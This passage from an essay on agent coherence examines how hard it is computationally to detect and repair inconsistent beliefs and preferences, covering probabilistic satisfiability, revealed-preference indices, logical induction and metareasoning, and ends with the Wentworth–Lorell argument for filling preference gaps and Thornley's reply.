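The problem is in NP, even though a proposed answer might be a list of 2ⁿ numbers. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if any distribution fits the m probabilities, then one fits that gives nonzero probability to at most m + 1 worlds, and anyone can check it quickly. The problem is also NP-hard, because giving every statement a probability of 1 turns it into ordinary satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of statements can all be true at once.

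Ordinary satisfiability becomes easy when each statement contains at most two basic statements joined by "or", with or without "not", as in "not A or B". Probabilistic satisfiability stays NP-complete even then. The proof turns a map into a set of beliefs. The question about the map, which is itself NP-complete, is whether three colours are enough to paint every region so that no two neighbours match. For each region the agent holds these beliefs:

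1. The region is red with probability 1/3, green with probability 1/3, and blue with probability 1/3.
2. It is certain that the region does not have two colours at once ("not red or not green", and so on).
3. For each neighbour, it is certain that the two regions are not both red, not both green, and not both blue.

The three colours of a region exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1, so each region has exactly one colour in every world with a positive probability. By the third rule, neighbours never match, so if the beliefs are consistent, each such world is a correct colouring of the map. Conversely, if a correct colouring exists, rotating its colours (red to green, green to blue, blue to red) gives two more. An agent that gives each of the three colourings a probability of 1/3 satisfies every belief on the list. Deciding whether the beliefs are consistent is therefore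 the same as deciding whether the map can be coloured.

The probabilities of 1/3 make this problem hard. If the agent held only the certain beliefs, it could satisfy them all by leaving every region unpainted. For four regions that all border one another, the list has 42 beliefs, each reasonable by itself. Together they are inconsistent because the four regions need four colours, but the beliefs about any three of the regions are consistent.

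The same proof covers an agent with some conditional probabilities, such as the probability of rain if the barometer falls. Conditional beliefs can also be tested by the betting standard of Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the Dutch book argument. In *Probabilistic Logic under Coherence*, Biazzo, Gilio and colleagues reduce this test to standard tasks in probabilistic logic, so methods for those tasks also apply to it.

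### A bookmaker has the same difficulty

Georgakopoulos and colleagues also study the dual of the linear program, in which rows and columns exchange roles. The dual has a variable for each of the agent's beliefs, and a solution to it proves that the beliefs are inconsistent. If we read the variables as stakes, a solution is a Dutch book.

To verify a candidate set of bets, one must find the world that is best for the agent and confirm that the agent still loses there. Finding that world is the maximum satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm for this problem could be run a modest number of times to solve probabilistic satisfiability quickly.

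A bookmaker looking for a sure profit in an agent's beliefs therefore has no easier a task than the agent has in finding the inconsistency itself. This weakens the case for expecting competition to remove such inconsistencies, since a rival would have to find them first. The agent may still incur a loss that nobody planned, and a bookmaker who chooses the questions can build them around a contradiction he already knows about.

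### Reading probabilities off a consistent model

An agent could avoid this check by storing one consistent model of the world and calculating every probability from it. Its beliefs would then agree by construction, but the computation would go into calculating the probabilities instead of checking them.

Even in a simple model of 100 fair coins tossed independently, computing the exact probability of a complicated statement F about how they land is NP-hard. The probability is above zero exactly when at least one arrangement of heads and tails makes F true, so a method that always computed it could also solve ordinary satisfiability. Estimating the probability to within a factor of ten is also NP-hard, because the estimate would have to be zero when the true probability is zero and positive otherwise.

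The agent can easily make a different sort of rough estimate by simulating the coins ten thousand times and counting how often F comes out true, which gives the probability to within a percentage point or two. This stops working when the agent has to take account of evidence. Suppose there is one more fair coin, X, and the agent learns that either X landed heads and F is true, or X landed tails and all 100 other coins landed heads. The second possibility can happen in exactly one way. If F can never be true, X certainly landed tails. If even one arrangement makes F true, the probability that X landed heads is at least 1/2. So an agent that could always estimate this probability to within 0.2 would know whether F can be true. Simulation fails because, when F is true in only a few arrangements, almost every simulated run contradicts the evidence and has to be thrown away.

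So a bounded agent has to approximate some of its answers even if its model is consistent, and these approximations can contradict one another, as the two estimates did in Arbital's example of the mathematical claim and its lemma.

### Finding a cycle among preferences

A contradiction among strict preferences between pairs of options always takes the form of a cycle, and a computer can look for one without considering possible worlds. It draws an arrow from each option to every option that the agent likes less, then repeatedly removes an option that has no arrow pointing to it. If this removes everything, the order of removal is a ranking that agrees with all the preferences. If instead every remaining option has an arrow pointing to it, following the arrows backward must eventually lead to an option already visited, which completes a cycle. The work grows with the number of pairs, which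 is about half a million for a thousand options.

Economists apply the same idea to shopping records. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on five pears when pears cost $2 each and apples cost $1. Five apples would have cost only $5, so the purchase reveals a preference for the pears. On a second trip, apples cost $2 and pears cost $1.20, and the shopper spends $10 on five apples when five pears would have cost $6, which reveals the opposite preference. Longer chains of purchases can produce the same kind of contradiction. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out all such contradictions, and Sydney Afriat proved that a shopper's records satisfy it exactly when some utility function would explain every purchase.

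*A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference* (Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma) gives a test whose running time grows with the square of the number of purchases. The previous standard method worked out every indirect preference and took time proportional to the cube. For ten thousand purchases, the new test takes roughly a hundred million steps instead of a trillion. It sorts the purchases into clusters in which a chain of direct preferences leads from each purchase to every other. The records fail if any direct preference within a cluster is strict. The paper also proves that no test's running time can grow much more slowly than the number of purchases times its logarithm.

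Testing purchase records for consistency is easy for a single chooser, but it becomes NP-complete if economists treat a household's shopping as the joint decision of several members with their own preferences.

### The smallest repair

Knowing that a cycle exists does not tell the agent which preference to change. Take an agent with a strict preference between every two of five options:

| Option | The agent prefers it to |
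|---|---|
| A | B, D, E |
| B | C |
| C | A, D, E |
| D | B, E |
| E | B |

These preferences contain seven cycles, such as A over B over C over A, and C over D over E over B over C. All seven include the preference for B over C. If the agent reverses that preference, every cycle disappears and the ranking is C, A, D, E, B.

An agent that met the cycles one at a time might not see this. If it noticed that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it could drop its preference for C over A, which would break that cycle but leave others. As long as it keeps its preference for B over C, it must give up at least three other preferences. For instance, it can reverse its preferences for C over A, D and E, which gives the ranking A, D, E, B, C, with C last instead of first as in the smaller repair.

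The feedback arc set problem asks for the smallest number of arrows whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* (Shiozawa, 2015) states the yes-or-no version, which asks whether removing at most k arrows can leave no cycles. That version is NP-complete for directed graphs in general. With five options, the agent could go through all 120 possible rankings and count how many of its preferences each one violates. With twenty options, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. Faster methods exist, but none is known to be fast on every large graph.

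### How far a shopper is from consistency

Real shopping records almost always fail the test. Dean (2015), in *Testing for Rationality*, points out that a single slip makes the whole data set fail, which would have economists call nearly everyone irrational. They therefore use indices that measure how much must change before the records become consistent, and each index amounts to a different idea of the smallest repair. For the shopper with the pears and apples, they come out as follows:

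| Index | What changes | Result for the two trips | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | All purchases are discounted by one common factor | 0.6 | Polynomial time |
| Varian | Each purchase has a discount factor of its own | 1 for the first trip, 0.6 for the second | NP-hard |
| Houtman-Maks | Whole purchases are dropped | One purchase of two remains | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Minimum cost | Single comparisons are ignored, at a price | $4 | NP-hard |

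The Afriat index is a number e between 0 and 1. A purchase counts as evidence that the shopper preferred it to another bundle only if the other bundle would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The five apples would have cost 50% of the first bill, and the five pears 60% of the second. If e is 0.6 or higher, both comparisons count, and they contradict each other. If e is just below 0.6, only the first counts, and the records are consistent.

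Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, explain why this index is easy to compute. Lowering e never adds an arrow to the graph, so if the records are consistent at one value of e, they are consistent at every lower value. A computer can list the values at which an arrow appears, test the middle one, discard the half that can no longer contain the answer, and repeat, which takes about twenty tests for a million values.

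This shortcut doesn't work for the Varian index, which allows a separate factor for each purchase, because the factors can trade off against one another. Relaxing one purchase a little may make it unnecessary to relax three others.

The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest set of purchases that are consistent with one another. To prove that it is hard to compute, Cherchye and colleagues turn a graph into shopping records. The graph could show which guests at a party are enemies, and finding the largest group with no enemies in it is a well-known NP-hard problem. For each guest, they invent a purchase of one unit of that guest's own good at a price of 1. At the time of that purchase, the goods of the guest's enemies cost almost nothing and everybody else's cost 2. If two guests are enemies, the shopper bought each one's good when the other's was nearly free, so the two purchases contradict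 each other. If they are not enemies, the shopper could not afford the other guest's good in either purchase, so the purchases show no preference between the two goods. The largest consistent set of purchases therefore corresponds to the largest group of guests with no enemies in it.

The two problems match so closely that an approximate answer to one is also an approximate answer to the other. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to find a consistent set even 1% as large as the largest.

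The same repair looks easier to approximate if we count the purchases removed instead of the ones kept. For this version, Boodaghians and Vetta report in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* that P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time methods that always come within a factor of 1.36 of the best answer. Ruling out every constant factor also requires assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, another unproved claim about which problems are hard. A repair can be nearly optimal by the first count and useless by the second. If the largest consistent set has 10 purchases out of 1,000, deleting all 1,000 removes only about 1% more than the minimum of 990, but keeps none of the 10.

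The minimum cost index, which Dean proposed with the economist Daniel Martin, drops individual comparisons, each at a cost equal to what the shopper would have saved by buying the other bundle. In the example, ignoring the first comparison costs $5 and ignoring the second costs $4, so the index is $4. Shiozawa proves that computing this index is NP-hard by translating any feedback arc set problem into shopping records where every comparison costs $1, so that the cheapest repair of the records gives the smallest repair of the original graph.

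### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases as problems grow, and several results suggest that many of the cases an agent meets are not hard.

One reason is that real problems often have a helpful structure. Boodaghians and Vetta show that when a shopper buys only two kinds of goods, every cycle of purchases contains two that contradict each other directly. The smallest repair then only has to deal with contradicting pairs, and they prove that finding it takes polynomial time. With three kinds of goods, the problem becomes NP-complete. There is a similar boundary between easy and hard cases for beliefs. Suppose each compound statement links at most two basic ones, and we draw a line between any two basic statements that appear together. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for cases where the lines form a tree, with no loops.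 The councillors' beliefs were hard to check in pairs because the lines between A, B and C form a loop.

Practical programs also run faster than the theory might suggest. In *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming*, Demuynck and Rehbeck express the Houtman-Maks index, a form of the Varian index and the minimum cost index as integer programs. These are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. General-purpose software can often solve them without trying every combination, because it can discard large groups at once. On sets of experimental choices from earlier studies, each index took less than three seconds to compute. These data sets contain few choices compared with the number an artificial agent might make in a day.

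For beliefs, Finger and De Bona wrote a solver in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (a later paper with the same main title) and looked for where the hard cases occur. In one of their examples, at least two of three friends are at a bar every night, and each claims to go on only 60% of nights. The claims can't all be true, because the three percentages would have to add up to at least 200, and they add up to 180.

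Finger and De Bona generated random problems and varied the number of logical rules per basic statement. As the number of rules rose, the share of problems with consistent probabilities fell from nearly all to nearly none. The solver was fast at both extremes and slowest in between, at about 3.9 rules per basic statement when there were 12 probabilities to satisfy. Outside this slow range, it took 0.76 seconds to find a solution for a problem with 400 basic statements and 50 probabilities, and 29.4 seconds to prove that another, with 200 basic statements and 100 probabilities, had none. Speed also depended heavily on the method, since their first attempt, which translated each problem into ordinary satisfiability, was almost unusable near the slow range even with six probabilities.

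Random problems may be a poor guide to an actual agent's beliefs, since its opinions about medicine, for example, are not connected at random. The results do show that an NP-complete problem can be manageable over much of its range.

An agent may also settle for a repair that isn't the smallest. For any ranking of its options, such as alphabetical order, either that ranking or its reverse respects at least half of the agent's strict preferences, because each preference agrees with one of the two. In the five-option example, alphabetical order respects seven of the ten preferences, and the best ranking respects nine. For the minimum cost index, Shiozawa points to existing approximation methods that run in polynomial time.

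An agent could easily become consistent if it didn't have to preserve its current preferences and beliefs. It could rank outcomes alphabetically, or become certain of one possible world chosen at random, without violating any axiom. It is harder to become consistent while keeping as much as possible of what the agent already wants and believes. Hardness results are therefore only weak evidence against the claim that a capable agent could be consistent, but stronger evidence against the claim that it could become a consistent version of itself with little computation.

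The problem is harder than the results suggest, because the quick test for cycles assumes that someone can list the options. Real options are usually combinations of features, and thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion combinations, with more than 10¹⁷ pairs to compare. An agent that computes a single number for each option and picks the highest avoids this problem, since a ranking by number can't contain a cycle. But an agent whose preferences come from many separate habits would have to search for cycles among options too numerous to list, which was Grace's worry about detection.

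Extra computing power helps much less with some consistency checks than with others. If a method's running time doubles with each new basic statement, a thousandfold faster computer can handle only about ten more statements. With the quadratic test for cycles, the same speedup lets the computer handle about thirty times as many options. An agent usually acquires more beliefs as it grows more capable, so on the hard cases its beliefs can outgrow its ability to check them.

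### Beliefs that become consistent only in the limit

The coherence test described so far assumes that the agent knows every logical connection between its statements. In mathematics this is impossible, because a perfectly consistent agent would have to be certain of every theorem that follows from its axioms, including theorems that nobody has proved yet.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, propose a weaker standard for a reasoner that works out logical facts over time. They treat its beliefs as prices on a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a 50% probability one day, anyone may buy or sell its shares that day for 50 cents.

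The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader can earn unlimited profits on this market over time. The traders are also bounded, since each must use a strategy computable in polynomial time and have a limit on how much it can lose. Garrabrant and colleagues derive several good properties from the condition that no such trader can earn unlimited profits. For example, a logical inductor learns to predict which statements are true faster than its underlying deductive process can prove them.

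The agent described earlier was 51% confident of a statement and 51% confident of its negation. If a reasoner on this market posted such prices every day, each time for a new statement, a trader could sell one share of the statement and one of its negation, collect $1.02, and owe exactly $1 whichever was true. This strategy needs hardly any computation and carries no risk, and its profits would eventually exceed any limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep making this mistake forever. It may still make it tomorrow, because one day's loss is only two cents, but beliefs fail the original Dutch book standard as soon as a single sure loss is possible.

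The longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), proves that a computable logical inductor exists. This is an advance over the exact standard, which no computer could meet for mathematics in general. But a computable algorithm need not be practical, since "computable" means only that a program would eventually produce each day's prices. Properties that hold in the limit also need not hold by any particular day. A trader can make only finite profits over any fixed number of days, so the condition alone does not restrict the prices that the reasoner posts in its first million days.

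## When is a repair worth what it costs?

Searching for inconsistencies uses computation that an agent could use for something else. Omohundro allowed for this when he predicted that a system would remove its irrationalities if doing so did not take too many resources. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, quotes the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more resources than it is worth. Thorstad thinks most philosophers will want to avoid this paradoxical conclusion. It sounds less strange if we judge the decision to leave an inconsistency alone separately from the choices that the inconsistency leads to. An agent may be right to leave a preference cycle alone even though the cycle leads it to make bad trades.

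### The condition for repair

Suppose a preference cycle could cost an agent something on n occasions. Let p be the chance that it does so on any one of them, and L the size of the loss. On the other side are D, the cost of detecting the cycle, R, the cost of changing the preference, and S, the cost of any side effects, such as good trades that the agent no longer makes. With everything in the same unit, repair pays when

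p × L × n > D + R + S

Suppose the taxi agent will spend 1,000 days in the Bay Area. All three taxis run on 5% of those days, and on each of them the agent goes round the loop once and loses $150. Its expected loss is 0.05 × $150 × 1,000 = $7,500. Finding the cycle costs $200 in computing, and removing the preference for Berkeley over San Jose costs another $50. Without that preference, the agent will also pass up a one-way trip from San Jose to Berkeley on 20 days, when the trip would have been worth $10 more than its fare, for a loss of $200. The total cost of the repair is $450, so the agent should make it.

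If all three taxis run on only one day in 10,000, the expected loss is $15, and the agent should keep its cycle. The break-even point is three days in 1,000.

These figures are for an agent that stops after one round. If it has $3,000 and keeps going until the money is gone, each bad day costs twenty times as much, so repair is worth its cost at a twentieth of the previous probability.

An agent has to pay for detection before it knows whether there is anything to repair. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a cycle like the one that costs $7,500. Repairing the cycle would be worth $7,250, after subtracting $250 for the change and its side effects. The search is therefore worth 10% of that, or $725, which is more than its $200 cost. At a 2% chance, the search is worth only $145, so the agent will reasonably not look, even if it does have the cycle.

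The agent could also wait. If it will notice its first pointless round trip, it gets the information for $150, which is less than the search costs. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find their weaknesses in advance. Searching in advance is worth most when the first loss would be very large or hard to notice. Omohundro's vulnerabilities include possible death as well as loss of resources, and an agent can't learn from a mistake that destroys it.

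### Where to stop spending

Omohundro described the best achievable expected utility as a curve that rises with computing resources, usually less and less steeply, and becomes flat once the system can work out the best action exactly. The designer should keep adding resources until the slope of the curve equals the utility given up for each additional unit of resources.

Suppose successive processors would add $800, $400, $200, $100 and $50 to the value of what a system achieves. If a processor costs $150, the designer should buy three. If the price falls to $75, a fourth becomes worth buying. The system is fully rational only at the point where another processor would add nothing. If the returns shrink smoothly to zero, a designer who pays anything for resources will stop before that point. A system can therefore still have some inconsistencies when no further improvement is worth its price.

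The rule works less well if the curve has steps. A search for cycles might save nothing until it is complete, so a designer who looks only at the next processor might stop too early.

Omohundro applied the same reasoning to the parts of a single system. A body has limited space for its heart and lungs, and if a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly smaller lungs would hurt, the body should have the larger heart. At the best division, a little extra space is worth the same in either organ. Repairs also compete for limited resources. If an agent has only $450, it shouldn't spend it on a repair that saves $600 when a better map at the same price would save $900.

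### The value of a computation

The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied how an agent should decide what to compute, which they called rational metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out a formal version of the problem. The agent's state is its current beliefs, and each computation has a cost and may change those beliefs. At any point the agent can stop and take the action that looks best. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all that computing. Stopping has a value of zero, so the agent stops when no computation has a positive value.

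Suppose the agent is in Berkeley, and a move to San Francisco is worth $60 to it and costs $50. If the onward taxis are not running, it stays in San Francisco and gains $10. If they are running, it will go all the way round and lose $150. By thinking about what it already knows, it can work out for certain whether they will run today. The table gives the value of this calculation before its cost:

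| Chance that the onward taxis run | Expected result without the calculation | Expected result with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9.84 (ride) | $9.99 | $0.15 |
| 1% | $8.40 (ride) | $9.90 | $1.50 |
| 6.25% | $0 (ride or stay) | $9.38 | $9.38 |
| 50% | $0 (stay) | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 90% | $0 (stay) | $1.00 | $1.00 |

If the calculation costs $2, it is worth doing at 6.25% and 50% but not in the other cases. A computation is valuable only if its result could change what the agent does, so thinking is most valuable when the agent's current beliefs leave its options nearly tied. At 0.1%, riding is almost certainly right, and the agent would learn little it could use.

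A repair is a computation whose result lasts, so its value adds up over all the later decisions it changes. The condition for repair therefore includes the number of occasions.

### Deciding whether to think also takes thought

To follow this rule exactly, the agent would have to work out the value of each computation before doing it, which itself takes computation. Thorstad's example is someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They can pick an amount at once or deliberate first. If they deliberate, they can also think about which method to use, then about how to choose a method, and so on without end. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this "Hamlet's problem", that of knowing when one has thought enough and should act.

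In practice the gains from each further level of thought usually shrink. Suppose thinking carefully about how much to save improves the decision by $500, about which method to use adds $50, and about how to choose a method adds $5. If each level of thought costs $20, the saver should think about the amount and the method and then stop. Thorstad notes that the cost also rises rapidly from one level to the next, which makes it even clearer where to stop. But the saver doesn't know these figures in advance, and finding them out would take more thought.

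Some theorists have tried to solve the problem mathematically by treating the infinite series of decisions as a single decision. Thorstad doubts that bounded agents are ever in the situation this model describes. He also reports that Philippe Mongin found a solution only for agents whose way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the state of the world, which means they ignore all evidence.

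Russell and Subramanian use chess to illustrate the difficulty in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. The statistician I. J. Good had defined a kind of rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A chess program that met this standard would examine whichever positions led it to the best move it could find in the time available. But choosing those positions can take an enormous amount of computation, and is often a harder problem than choosing a move. Russell and Subramanian conclude that designers should look for the best program instead of the best deliberation for each decision.

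An agent can escape the regress by using a stopping rule that it has not proved is best. Chess programs do well with simple rules that limit how many moves ahead they look. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes "myopic" metareasoning, which considers only the immediate benefit of the next computation. Programs that use it have done better at approximate planning than programs that do not reason about their own computation.

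Training can also produce a stopping rule. According to the forum post *How should LLM agents spend their test time compute*, one research team rewarded language models for extra reasoning steps only when they improved expected accuracy enough. The models generated roughly 20–37% less text and did about as well. This is evidence that a system can learn when to stop thinking about a problem, but not that it can learn which of its own inconsistencies to look for.

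Any such rule will miss some errors. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would prevent this mistake, but much of the effort would go into answers that were already right. A good policy accepts some risk of missing errors and some risk of needless checking. People tend not to make the mistake when the puzzle has different numbers, which Thorstad takes as a sign that their checking is well judged overall.

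The same trade-off applies to an agent checking its own preferences. It can't work out the best set of repairs without knowing the value of every possible search, so it must rely on rough signals, such as having lost money and gained nothing for it. A myopic rule, which judges each step by its immediate benefit, is particularly bad at finding cycles. Looking at one preference in a cycle usually changes no decision, and the benefit comes only when the agent has put them all together, so an agent following this rule might never start looking.

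### Cheaper substitutes for repair

An agent can also prevent the loss without changing its preferences, for example by remembering its past trades. Suppose the taxi agent refuses to return to any city it has paid to leave. Starting in Berkeley, it pays to go to San Francisco and then to San Jose, where it stops. It can no longer go round forever, but it has spent $100 to reach a city it likes less than the one it started in.

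A slightly better rule is that the agent never moves to a city it likes less than its current city or any city it has left. The agent pays $50 to go to San Francisco, which it prefers to Berkeley. It could then take a taxi to San Jose, but it likes San Jose less than Berkeley, so it stays in San Francisco. It has paid for one move it wanted and wasted nothing. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it prefers San Jose to San Francisco.

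This rule also defeats the trader who asked the agent for $50 to go away and would otherwise offer it free moves, first to San Jose and then to San Francisco. The agent knows that it will refuse San Jose, because it is in Berkeley and likes Berkeley more. It will then move to San Francisco for free, so it has no reason to pay. However, it must refuse San Jose even though it prefers San Jose to San Francisco, where it will end up. Gustafsson's objection to choosing against one's own preference applies here, but the agent loses no money.

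Whether this takes less computation than repair depends on how long the agent will trade. It has to compare each new option with all those it has given up, so 100 trades take about 5,000 comparisons. Checking every pair among 1,000 options for cycles takes about 500,000. But after 10,000 trades among the same 1,000 options, the agent might have made nearly 10 million comparisons, far more than if it had checked every pair at the start. The record of past options also takes up memory. Omohundro argued that the only purpose of a memory is to improve later decisions, so a rational system would keep important memories in full, compress less important ones and forget the rest. By that standard, a list of three cities is worth keeping, but a full record of every option the agent has turned down may not be.

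Keeping to a plan can work even better. If the agent decides in the morning to take one taxi to San Francisco and no others, it gains $10 whether or not the onward taxis run. This is slightly better than calculating whether they will run, even if the calculation is free. But a plan only works for situations the agent has foreseen, and the agent must stick to it when the taxi to San Jose arrives.

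If a loss requires another party, such as a bookmaker, the agent can avoid that party, but it also loses whatever it would have gained from the honest offers it refuses. If one trader in 100 would take $150 from the agent and each of the others offers a trade worth $10, an agent that avoids them all gives up $990 to save $150. Avoidance saves money if more than one trader in 16 is dishonest, or if the agent can easily identify the dishonest traders and avoid only them. It doesn't prevent the loss in the taxi loop, which requires no opponent.

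Once one of these substitutes is in place, the expected loss from the cycle is close to zero, so even a repair that takes few resources is no longer worthwhile. An argument about waste therefore supports the prediction that a capable agent will stop wasting resources, but not the stronger prediction that its preferences will become consistent. Arbital allows for this by excepting harmless inconsistencies. People could still observe the inconsistency in such an agent. Under the better memory rule, the taxi agent ends up in San Francisco if it starts in Berkeley, in San Jose if it starts in San Francisco, and in Berkeley if it starts in San Jose, and no single ranking of the cities explains all three choices.

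### Growing resources and growing numbers of options

Any given repair gets cheaper as an agent's resources grow. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, detecting and changing the taxi agent's preference costs $25 instead of $250. The side effects are missed trips, so they still cost $200. The break-even probability therefore falls from 3 days in 1,000 to 1.5, and free computing would lower it only to about 1.3.

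But a more capable agent usually has more options to choose among and more beliefs to reconcile. How many more it can handle depends on how it keeps them consistent. The table shows what an agent can afford if its computing power grows a thousandfold and it could only just do the work before:

| What the agent does | How the work grows | Growth it can keep up with |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs a fixed list of inconsistencies | Stays the same | Any |
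| Calculates one score for each option | With the number of options | 1,000 times as many options |
| Checks every pair of options for cycles | With the square of the number of options | About 32 times as many options |
| Checks its beliefs against every possible world | Doubles with each basic statement | About ten more basic statements |

An agent with 1,000 options needs about half a million comparisons to check every pair. Suppose it has just enough computing power to do this, and its power then grows a thousandfold, so that it can make 500 million comparisons. If it now has 10,000 options, there are about 50 million pairs, and checking them all takes a tenth of its power. If it has 100,000 options, there are about 5 billion pairs, and it can check only a tenth of them. More generally, the agent can still check every pair if the number of options grows more slowly than the square root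 of its computing power.

Whether real agents stay within that limit is unclear, since each new yes-or-no feature that an agent learns to take into account doubles its options. Five new features give it 32 times as many options, which uses up the whole thousandfold increase. Ten give it about 1,000 times as many, and the number of pairs grows a millionfold. An agent that scores each option separately can cope with ten new features, but the scores depend on its beliefs, and checking those may be much harder. (The last row of the table assumes the crudest method, and real sets of beliefs are often easier to check.)

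Options also differ in how often they matter. Suppose choices among 1,000 of the agent's 100,000 options make up 90% of its decisions. Checking those 1,000 options takes only half a million comparisons, about 0.1% of the number it can make. The agent can remove the inconsistencies that would cost it most while leaving most pairs unchecked. The stakes may also rise as an agent becomes more capable. If a trip around the loop costs $150,000 instead of $150, repair is worthwhile at a probability 1,000 times lower. An agent can therefore lose less to its inconsistencies each year even as their number grows.

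This favours Yudkowsky's prediction over the stronger claim that agents approach full consistency. His prediction covers only large inconsistencies that humans could name in advance. Humans don't get better at foreseeing these as the agent gains computing power, so they are more like the fixed list in the table, and a sufficiently capable agent has the resources to deal with all of them. It might repair its preferences or adopt a rule that makes the inconsistency harmless.

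## Would an agent fill the gaps in its preferences?

Gaps in an agent's preferences, such as being unable to compare an apple with an orange, seem safer than cycles because the agent can refuse to trade across a gap and keep what it has. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of AI agents, once argued for this reason that a market of traders could be impossible to exploit even if it had no utility function. Nate Soares persuaded him that he was wrong. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, develops Soares's point into the most explicit argument that an agent would modify itself toward a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent with gaps does better by its original preferences if it commits to filling the gaps.

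### Two people and one pizza

John and David must choose a pizza together, and each has a utility for every topping:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The pair prefers one topping to another only if both members do. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. No utility function fits these preferences. If a gap meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore as each other, but the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

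They start with cheese and get three offers, each to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one. Either can veto a swap. Wentworth and Lorell don't specify the odds, so suppose each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage, which makes 64 equally likely sequences.

If the offers are mushroom, anchovy, mushroom, John vetoes the anchovy and they end with mushroom. If the offers are anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom, David vetoes the pepperoni and they end with anchovy. Without those two vetoes, they would end with anchovy in the first case and pepperoni in the second. Across the two cases, they would still get one anchovy pizza, but the other would be pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

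So they could sign a contract before the offers arrive. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. The table counts the final pizzas over the 64 sequences and adds up each person's utility:

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 207 | 207 |
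| Only John gives up his | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 | 214 | 202 |
| Only David gives up his | 4 | 19 | 4 | 37 | 202 | 217 |
| Both give up theirs | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 208 | 214 |
| John gives up his, and David does so with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 210 | 210 |

Neither would give up a veto alone, but both gain if they do it together. The plain exchange favours John, and David would lose by it if there were more chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is a random draw, made as soon as the two sign, to settle who gives up a veto. The probabilities are set to leave the expected amount of anchovy unchanged. In this example John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability two-thirds. The only difference from the original arrangement is that three of the four mushroom pizzas become pepperoni.

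### The general claim

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if there are three options, such as mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, where the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. They claim that an agent with such preferences can always fill the gaps, perhaps at random, in a way that moves some probability from a less preferred option to a more preferred one.

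In their argument, the agent adds two new preferences, each with an adjustable probability. Preferring the third option over the first makes the third more frequent, and preferring the second over the third makes it less frequent. If adding both for certain leaves the third option rarer than before, as when anchovy falls from 9 to 7, the agent still adds the first preference for certain but lowers the probability of adding the other. The third option's frequency changes smoothly with that probability, so at some probability it equals its original value.

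If no such trio exists, the remaining gaps behave like ties. The agent can group the options it has no preference between, then rank and number the groups, and those numbers are a utility function. For example, when the draw lets David keep his veto, anchovy and pepperoni tie for second place behind sausage. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences with a utility function are stable, because an agent has an incentive to change any others.

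They present this as an intuitive sketch and list several limits:

- John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, but when they trade they take whatever both like better at that moment. Wentworth and Lorell think this odd mixture is realistic where a designer, evolution or a training process with foresight shapes an agent that has none.
- If each offer named both pizzas, such as a sausage pizza for a mushroom one, it could be worth taking mushroom in order to trade it later. The argument must then use the value of holding a topping at a given time, which changes as the offers run out and as the pair learn what others want. The contract would have to commit them to a policy and not to a fixed ranking.
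- If John and David expect different offers, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they could then gain by betting with each other.

The argument also implies that someone could earn a fee by arranging such contracts in real markets. Most economists deny that a single utility function describes most markets, and Wentworth and Lorell ask why those economists have not become rich by arranging the contracts. But if the gains are real and traders still have not collected them, the obstacles to filling gaps may be large, as they seem to be for the company boards that keep voting in cycles.

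### Thornley's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that John and David lose because of how they decide, not because of the gaps in their preferences. They follow what he calls a myopic veto rule, refusing any swap for a pizza that either utility function ranks below the one they have. He proposed a different rule, Caprice, under which an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that at least one of its utility functions ranks higher and none ranks lower. The agent may choose freely among the remaining sequences.

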